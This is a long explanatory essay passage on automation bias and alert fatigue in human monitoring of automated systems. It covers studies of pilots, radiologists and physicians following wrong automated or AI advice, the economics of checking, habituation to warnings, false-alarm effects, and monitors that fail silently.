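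The 1992 results pose a more direct problem for Moray and Inagaki. Over a full cycle of blocks, the group with varying reliability faced the same number of failures as the average person in the constant group, but caught far more of them without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management. If the constant group had been dividing its attention optimally, catching more failures should have meant doing worse on the other tasks. With only 24 people, a small decline may have gone undetected. But the most likely explanation is that the constant group could have checked more with little effect on its other tasks, even though nobody had defined how much checking was enough.

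### What is a check worth?

Senders's model concerns how fast a signal changes and leaves out what a missed change would cost. For someone who reviews separate items, such as payments or diagnoses, the cost can go straight into the calculation. On average, a check pays when

error rate × catch rate × cost of a missed error > cost of the check.

Suppose one item in 1,000 contains an error, a check catches 80% of errors, and each missed error takes 600 minutes to fix. Each check then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.8 × 600 = 0.48 minutes, or about 29 seconds. Checking is worthwhile if it takes 20 seconds per item, but a two-minute check takes about four times as long as it saves.

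This assumes that the reviewer cares about the whole loss. If she bears only a tenth of it, because the rest falls on customers or another department, the check is worth only about three seconds of her time. RTInsights' *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, an opinion article, describes a common arrangement in which the operations team handles alerts while the risk team answers for losses. Staff in such a firm may check too little for the firm's good, even though each is responding sensibly to her own incentives. Urging them to be more careful would not change those incentives.

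The table gives the same calculation for two error rates. The last column shows the result of spending two minutes on each of 1,000 items.

| Error rate | Value of a check if the reviewer bears the whole loss | Value if she bears a tenth | Net result of 1,000 two-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 29 seconds | 3 seconds | 1,520 minutes lost |
| 1 in 100 | 4.8 minutes | 29 seconds | 2,800 minutes saved |

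It makes sense to skip a two-minute check only when fewer than one item in 240 is wrong.

The formula's inputs are less stable than they appear. People miss more errors when errors are rare, and if the catch rate drops from 80% to 50%, the value of a check falls from 29 seconds to 18. Checks also produce false objections. If a reviewer objects to one sound item in 100, and each objection causes ten minutes of needless work, the value of every check falls by about six seconds. The harm from a missed error may be the hardest input to estimate. An average loss of 600 minutes could come from a thousand similar nuisances or from one disaster among many minor errors, and a waterworks should not treat these alike.

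### Learning that the error rate has changed

Reviewers decide how closely to check a system based on how often they believe it makes errors. In a 2012 paper that Aerossurance discusses, Gemma Innes-Jones described operators as weighing the perceived benefit of monitoring less, a lighter workload, against the perceived risk that the automation will fail. If the true risk rises but the perceived risk does not, operators will monitor too little, even though their reasoning has not changed.

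Suppose a software update raises the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A check is now worth 4.8 minutes, so the reviewer who had rightly given up her two-minute checks should resume them at once. But she has no way of knowing that the error rate has risen, because she would have learned it from the checks. She may eventually hear of the errors through complaints, but by then the losses have occurred, and the complaints may go to somebody else. RTInsights makes the related point that a false alarm creates visible work, while a real problem that a trusted system misses leaves no record to follow up.

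Besides catching the occasional error, checks therefore provide information about how common errors are, a benefit the formula leaves out. Suppose the reviewer checks 300 items chosen at random. She has a 91% chance of finding at least one error if the error rate has risen to 1%, but only a 21% chance if it is still 0.1%. Finding one would be a good reason to check more for a while, though it would not prove that the rate had changed. At two minutes each, the 300 checks take 600 minutes, the same amount of time lost to one missed error. If the rate has risen to 1% and nobody checks, every further 1,000 items will contain about ten errors, and about 6,000 minutes will be lost.

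She has to choose the items at random, because if she checks only those that look suspicious, she may catch more errors per hour but will learn little about errors in items that look normal. At 50 random checks a week, she would need six weeks to reach 300, which may be too slow for software that its makers update every month.

People can mistake the absence of trouble for evidence of safety, as a team of workers did before a near miss on a British railway in 2015. The team, near Doncaster, had walked back from its place of work while trains were still running, and nothing had happened. After lunch the workers assumed they could do the same again, though the first walk was almost no evidence of how likely a train was. All of them later agreed that complacency was a factor, according to Aerossurance's account of the official investigation. No automation was involved, but an operator reasons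 the same way when she takes a quiet night as proof that her instruments work.

An operator who seldom checks is thus efficient rather than complacent only if two conditions hold. There must be a standard for how much checking is enough, based on the error rate, the catch rate and the full loss, including the part that falls on other people. She must also keep learning about the error rate, so that the standard can change when the system does. Setting the standard is largely her employer's task, since she cannot easily estimate losses she never sees.

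By this test, the waterworks operator may have been right to cut her water samples from one every two hours to one a night. One sample a night would still have shown her within a day that the screen had gone wrong. Once she stopped sampling altogether, her only information about the chlorine came from the instruments she had used the samples to check.

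## How often do people follow a wrong recommendation?

An automated system can fail by not reporting a problem or by recommending the wrong action. Parasuraman's flight experiments tested only the first kind of failure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), and their participants had accurate instruments in front of them throughout.

### Students with accurate instruments

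Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

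*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, reports that the aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

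These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing in a questionnaire that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they left the monitoring to the aid without thinking it especially accurate. But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been explaining away their own mistakes.

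The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.7. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. On average, each failure lost about four times as many correct responses as each success added. If those rates held, the aid would have to fail at about one event in five before students did better without it. But this count weights all errors equally, and an aid that prevents many trivial slips may not be worth having if it also causes one disaster.

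In a further experiment by Skitka, 144 students had somewhat lower error rates, following 54% of the wrong instructions and missing 31% of the unannounced events. Neither sharing the monitoring with a second student nor seeing the word "Verify" beside every instruction significantly changed either rate.

### Pilots and the false engine fire

Professional pilots also followed false warnings. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would help them recognise an engine fire. When the warning display falsely indicated a fire, virtually all of them shut down the engine.

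The pilots knew the right rule but did not apply it. In a questionnaire after the flights, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They therefore rejected a possible defence of their actions, that ignoring a real fire may be far worse than shutting down a sound engine. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared, so asking people whether they checked is a poor way to find out.

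Aviation Today mentions another study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

### Is wrong advice worse than no advice?

Skitka's students followed wrong instructions at a higher rate than they missed unannounced events. The comparison is not quite fair, because any response to an unannounced event, even the wrong one, counted as noticing it. Christopher Wickens and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015). People diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system with an aid that was right several times in a row. When the aid first failed, it gave one group no diagnosis and another group a wrong one. The wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more than the missing one. People who got no diagnosis took longer and lost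 some accuracy, but most of them could still work out the fault.

The likely reason is that someone who expects a diagnosis and gets none knows she has to find the fault herself. A wrong diagnosis gives her an answer, which removes her reason to search. To avoid following it, she has to consult another source, notice that it contradicts the machine, and believe that source over the machine. If she managed each step 80% of the time, she would avoid only about half the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

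This ranking assumes that the operator knows there is a problem. If the chlorine at her waterworks is slowly falling and she doesn't know it, nothing prompts her to look, and the fault could go on all night. A wrong recommendation at least gives her something to check.

### Wrong advice in medicine

The best-known medical experiment is *Automation bias in mammography*, by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Beside each mammogram, they saw a rating from what they believed was a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten simulated ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

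The exact results in the first three rows of the table come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The other rows come from two later experiments. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw a language model's estimates of cancer risk, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested clinicians who saw a diagnosis suggested by a computer.

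| Who decided | What they had to get right | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Mammogram rating | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Mammogram rating | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Mammogram rating | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Radiology residents | What to do next for the patient | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Clinicians | Autism diagnosis | 62.5% | 40.0% |

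The gaps in the table probably overstate the harm that wrong advice does, because they compare it with correct advice, which itself improves accuracy. Suppose doctors working alone would be right 70% of the time, and that correct advice raises this to 85% while wrong advice lowers it to 55%. The gap is 30 points, but wrong advice lowers accuracy by only 15. To measure the harm directly, researchers need a group with no advice, as Skitka had. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports such a comparison from a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

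The most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to be right despite a wrong rating, and among the residents, only those early in their training did markedly worse with wrong estimates. But Mosier's group found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. The two findings may be compatible, because the radiologists' experience was in reading mammograms and the AI product was new to them, while experienced pilots have also spent years with automation that nearly always worked.

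### Doctors with a language model

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

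*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

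The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger, since these averages cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the whole difference came from those three, the loss on them was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on the other participants, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on the flawed cases. Both figures are rough, because a physician who spotted one error may have stopped trusting the correct recommendations too.

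The trial shows that training does not make doctors immune. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it.

In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating derived from three different language models and shown with a coloured traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so doctors seem able to use information about which recommendations are doubtful. Because both groups received flawed recommendations, the trial does not show how much of the harm the warnings removed. The warnings would also presumably fail whenever the three models made the same mistake.

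All of these results cover cases where the advice was wrong, so how often people make such errors at work also depends on how often the advice is wrong. Spichak (2024), in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, describes an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Those automation bias errors affected fewer than two scans in 100, while clinicians without the AI made mistakes on nearly 13 in 100.

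Wrong advice made up 30% of Dratsch's later cases and half of Qazi's flawed set, so the first-failure effect may also make people look more careful in these trials than they are in practice. But no patient was at risk in these simulations, and some doctors might have checked harder if one had been.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Training and official procedures also affect whether people defer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles, and both offer similar settings, from manual identification to automatic firing that a person can only halt.

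The Army's 2002 guidance for the Patriot missile system made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to decide. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Some of the incidents happened in a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator had to approve the engagement, and the operator confirmed the wrong identification.

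The Navy gives people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar contact, even when AEGIS could do so itself, and a training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an AEGIS ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. They would not have fired if they had relied on AEGIS, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported it as military and descending.

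The comparison makes it plausible that doctrine changes how people use the same kind of machine, but it is weak evidence of how much, because it rests on four incidents and the conditions of combat differed. The Navy manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. Sailors who follow the manual also assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get a correct identification signal. If that assumption is more dangerous than the machine's answer, teaching sailors to doubt the machine does little good.

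### When do people reject good advice?

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

Doctors may also fail to benefit from a language model that is better than they are. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with a language model scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional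 group. Distrust of the model is one possible explanation. *Tool to Teammate* mentions another, that the doctors lacked the skill and experience to prompt it well. Qazi's physicians, by contrast, received a finished recommendation for each case, which is easier to adopt, whether it is right or wrong.

Algorithm aversion and automation bias are compatible, because the same person could refuse to choose an algorithm in Dietvorst's experiment and still follow automated instructions in Skitka's. Dietvorst's participants had no other task, and they chose between forecasters after seeing how well each had done. Skitka's students had to respond within seconds while steering, and they seldom learned whether the last instruction had been wrong.

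In 2022, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction that other information called into question. Some believed it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. Skitka did not compare her aid with a human adviser, so these results don't contradict hers. But they do suggest that some of what researchers call automation bias is a readiness to follow any adviser who seems competent.

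Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for *selective adherence*, which is following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it in a sample of 904 people, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, but not among 1,345 civil servants. They tested the civil servants shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. Given these mixed results, selective adherence is a plausible risk that needs more evidence.

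The difficulty of checking probably matters most. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to verify independently, and that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Time pressure and competing tasks make checking harder, so they should have a similar effect. Seeing advice before forming a view may also increase deference, which is why some designs make reviewers decide first. People are more likely to reject good advice when they have seen the system fail, have time to think, and trust their own judgement. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so their relative importance is unknown.

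## Why do people stop reading alerts?

Skitka's students and Dratsch's radiologists made mistakes by trusting what a machine told them. People also make the opposite mistake and close a machine's messages without reading them. Hospital staff usually call this alert fatigue, but the term covers at least three causes. The waterworks operator who silences her alarm for the thirtieth time this week may be so used to it that she no longer takes in the message. She may take it in but assume it is false, because the last 29 were. Or she may think it could be real but have four other alarms to deal with.

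Researchers seldom separate these causes. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts to doctors and found only one that specified how to measure alert fatigue. That review used the number of alerts doctors received, which doesn't show whether they had stopped reading them.

### Habituation to a familiar image

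Anderson, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply as the same warnings reappeared. In a related experiment by the same group, the drop was already large at the second viewing. Activity also fell for images of ordinary software, but by less. The researchers concluded that this habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, and that people don't ignore warnings out of laziness or carelessness.

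Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, use a theory from the 1970s to explain why people stop reading alerts. People form a mental model of an image when they first see it. They unconsciously compare later images with that model, and if the two match, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the image. Someone can therefore recognise a warning and close it without reading it. In one experiment the paper cites, people saw a rapid series of identical dialog boxes before the text changed, and only 14% noticed immediately.

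Vance and colleagues studied how habituation develops over a working week by scanning 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day the participants rated the severity of 40 security warnings, each shown four times for three seconds. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied, with a warning symbol, a red background, or a wobble or zoom as they appeared. The researchers also included new images every day to distinguish habituation from general tiredness.

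People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in each image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number by about 0.25, so people looked at about 0.75 fewer points on the fourth viewing of a warning than on the first. Overnight, the number rose by an average of 0.37, recovering about half of that loss. The scans also showed recovery on most mornings, but no statistically significant recovery on the fifth day. It is less clear whether recovery shrinks steadily from night to night, because the eye-tracking data supported this but the scans did not.

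Changing how warnings looked slowed habituation but didn't prevent it. Eye movements declined about a third more slowly within a day for varied warnings than for fixed ones, and about a fifth more slowly over the week. Overnight recovery was no greater for the varied warnings.

People in a scanner have no reason to obey a warning, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment on students' own phones. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students chose and installed three apps from an online store the researchers had built. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average, and just over a third listed a risky permission.

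At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the changing appearance probably accounts for most of the 21-point gap.

The second group also declined, by 11 points, and the reason is less clear. Habituation may have continued more slowly, but the students could also have stopped believing the warnings. The researchers had checked that all the apps were safe, so nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky-looking one. Rejecting an app also meant more work, because the student had to find another to make up the day's three.

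### Disbelief after false alarms

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alert. Suppose a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intruders, has a detector that flags 99% of real attacks (its hit rate, or sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of harmless events (its specificity). If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a million events will include 100 attacks, and the detector will flag 99 of them. It will also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which is 9,999 false alerts.

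share of alerts that are real = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) calls this share the alarm's positive predictive value and stresses that it depends on how common the problem is, as well as on the technology. The table shows the same detector at four levels of prevalence.

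| Prevalence of attacks | Real alerts per million events | False alerts per million events | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

When attacks are this rare, making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. If it caught every attack, it would produce one more real alert per million events, and the share of real alerts would stay at 1%. But if it wrongly flagged only one harmless event in 10,000 instead of one in 100, about half of its alerts would be real. The team could try to do this by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

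At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, an analyst has to investigate an average of 102 alerts to find one attack. At five minutes each, that takes eight and a half hours, nearly all of it spent on false alerts. After many false alarms, people often respond slowly to new alerts or ignore them. This is called the **cry-wolf effect**.

Some people respond to only a fraction of alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

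Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true and she responds to a quarter of them at random, she will make the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). If she ignored them all, she would be right 75% of the time. If a missed alarm would be too harmful to risk, she should respond to every one, because matching would still miss three-quarters of the true alarms.

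A group's average response rate can also look like probability matching when few of its members are doing it. Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant with an alarm they couldn't check against other information. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, the average response rate was close to the share of true alarms. But of the 35 students in these groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to practically all. Ignoring the alarms made sense in this experiment, since students lost no more points for missing a fault than for responding needlessly, and they could spend the time on their other task.

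In a further experiment, Manzey and colleagues let students check the alarms against other data, and the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. This held even when checking took more effort, although adding another task affected the result. People are apparently more willing to take a doubtful alarm seriously if they can check whether it is true.

This may explain why air traffic controllers showed no sign of the effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar records from five control centres, covering 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close together. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Yet at centres with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert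 sounded. They were already watching the traffic, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe the alert.

Student pilots behaved differently in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, where they watched for conflicting traffic while doing a task similar to flying. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with them less and did better at the flying task. The students had to balance watching for traffic against the flying task, whereas separating aircraft is a controller's main job.

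The controllers' results may not apply where nearly every alert is false, because more than half of their alerts were true. A comparison of only five centres could also easily miss a moderate effect. Other studies of air traffic control found higher rates of false or needless alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centres were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. In one West African airspace, experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024).

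### Too many alerts at once

People may also ignore alerts they believe because they receive too many. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared this explanation with desensitisation, in which people gradually respond less to a repeated alert. They analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at health centres in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013.

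The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example to vaccinate a patient or order a test, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them, but accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, such as a drop from 20% to 14%. The number of patients they saw and visits they handled in a year made no measurable difference. Getting many reminders in one visit may therefore make clinicians dismiss more of them, while their yearly workload doesn't seem to matter.

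Clinicians' acceptance rate may have fallen because they were short of time, even if they read each reminder as carefully as before. Suppose a doctor has time to act on one reminder per visit, however many appear. If the number of reminders rises from three to four, her acceptance rate will drop from 33% to 25%, even though she still acts on one. The clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2 reminders per visit. If they had acted on a fixed number, one more reminder would have lowered their acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error (18% to 40%).

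Many alerts also repeated ones the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. These repeats made up a median of 26% of a clinician's reminders and 32% of drug warnings. The acceptance rate was 10% lower for every additional five percentage points in a clinician's share of repeated reminders. Clinicians dismissed 88% of repeats of reminders they had first dismissed, and 52% of repeats of those they had first accepted. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

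Ancker and colleagues count repeated alerts as a form of overload, because they take effort to dismiss and usually add little information. But a repeated alert also looks familiar, so habituation could also explain why clinicians dismiss it. Or the clinician may remember the case, and a good reason to dismiss a warning in March will probably still apply in June.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked monthly acceptance rates for six reminders that the health centres introduced during the study. If clinicians had gradually begun to ignore them, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65 showed this pattern, and many of those patients would already have had the vaccine by later in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months before declining, and the other three had no clear trend.

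The study covered only six reminders, and its monthly averages would miss a drop within the first few viewings, like the drop seen in the brain scans. These clinicians also received thousands of reminders a year, so a new one may have looked familiar from the start. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The study is evidence against a steady decline over months for these six reminders, but it doesn't conflict with the finding that people habituate to warnings within days.

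### How often do hospital staff dismiss alerts?

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint posted before peer review, covers 44 studies of drug interaction warnings. The pooled dismissal rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%. Estimates of inappropriate dismissals ranged from 3% to over 90%. Only five studies looked at clinical outcomes.

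Alerts may be useful even when people dismiss most of them. According to *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient safety evidence, ordering systems with medication alerts are associated with fewer medication errors, even though in many studies clinicians dismiss most of the alerts. Whether those dismissals are appropriate depends largely on the type of alert.

Staff can dismiss alerts at a high rate without having become tired of them. In the interview study *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that came at the wrong moment. One opened records with a specific goal in mind and didn't want to stop to update a patient's resuscitation status. Some others said they felt no fatigue because the alerts were ineffective and they didn't rely on them. Staff like these could dismiss most alerts from their first day,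 with no decline in attention.

A low dismissal rate can also be misleading. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work. In some cases, staff had deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms. A disabled alarm produces no alerts to dismiss, so the dismissal rate may fall even though staff are not responding better.

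### Why the cause matters for the remedy

If people have stopped noticing an alert because it always looks the same, changing its appearance or showing it less often should help. Neither change would make a mostly false alert more believable. If an alert is false 99 times out of 100, people will probably learn to disbelieve it however its appearance changes. Regaining their trust would require fewer false alerts, or at least a quick way to check them. A doctor who received six alerts in a ten-minute visit would be overloaded even if all of them were accurate. She would need fewer alerts per visit, and the repeats should be removed first.

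The wrong remedy can also do harm. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate dismissals but not the highest dismissal rate overall. If staff had been ignoring all alerts, the rates should have been similar for every type. Staff may instead have misjudged how serious these warnings were. In that case, stating the danger more clearly would probably help more than issuing fewer warnings, which could remove some that mattered.

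It can also be hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital study in which pharmacists' dismissal rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen this much even if the pharmacists paid no more attention than before. Suppose they had been accepting seven of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always dismissed. They would then accept the same seven out of 50, a dismissal rate of 86%. The change would have saved them time without helping them catch any more problems.

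Ray and colleagues recommend defining alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. To apply this definition, a hospital has to know how staff responded when an alert was new and which responses were appropriate. A fall would not show why responses had worsened, but the hospital could test for habituation by changing only the alert's appearance for a randomly chosen half of the staff, as Vance's group did with its students. If that half responded better and the improvement lasted, habituation would be a likely cause. If their responses did not improve, the hospital would have more reason to check how many alerts were false and how many arrived at once.

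## What happens when a display always shows green?

An operator who gets thirty false alarms in a week has to silence each one, but a green light requires no action. If she sees it and carries on with other work, she has responded correctly, and she would have done the same if she hadn't looked. False alarms reduce her compliance with alerts, while green lights increase her reliance on the absence of alerts, because almost every time she does nothing, nothing goes wrong.

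Software can record the click an operator makes to dismiss an alert. A green display requires no click, so the log of a quiet night looks the same whether the operator studied the screen every few minutes or slept.

### What green can mean

When the chlorine light at a waterworks is green, the operator takes it to mean that the chlorine level is normal, and she is usually right. But the level may be falling and not yet have reached the limit at which the light turns red. The sensor may have stopped sending readings at midnight, so that the light still reflects the last reading. Or the program that compares readings with the limit may have crashed, in which case the light will stay green whatever the chlorine level is.

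Routine maintenance can result in old data. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes a device that was supposed to update data every five minutes. On the day of the 2003 North American blackout, a technician failed to restore it properly after servicing, and an analyst who thought it was working again went to lunch.

### The silent monitor in numbers

A detector like the one in the last section catches 99% of faults and correctly passes 99% of sound checks. If one check in 10,000 has a fault, a million checks will include 100 faults. The detector will catch 99 of them and show green for the other one, as well as for 989,901 sound checks.

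chance that a green is wrong = missed faults ÷ all greens = 1 ÷ 989,902 ≈ one in a million

Suppose the detector has stopped working and its light is stuck on green. In a million readings, it will show green every time, including the 100 times there is a fault. The chance that a green is wrong is then one in 10,000, the same as the chance of a fault without a detector, so green carries no information. The risk is about a hundred times higher than the operator has reason to think.

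A monitor may also be down only part of the time. The table shows how this affects the risk if the light stays green during the outages.

| Share of checks when the monitor is down | Faults behind a green, per million checks | Chance that a green is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 in 497,000 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the detector is down 1% of the time, the risk of a fault behind a green display doubles. A more sensitive detector would only partly reduce that risk. If it caught 99.9% of faults but was still down 1% of the time, faults behind a green display would fall from 2 to 1.1 per million checks, and nearly all of the remaining faults would occur while it was down.

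False alarms can help the operator notice that the detector has stopped working. While this detector works, it raises an alert at about one check in 100. If the alerts occur at random, a working detector has only about a 5% chance of showing green 300 times in a row, so a run that long is a reason to suspect that it has stopped. Reducing false alarms to one in 10,000 sound checks is still worthwhile, but the operator will then have to see about 15,000 greens in a row before she has equally good reason to suspect a failure.

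### Three Mile Island: a light that showed a command

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as designed when pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, but failed to close when the pressure dropped. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

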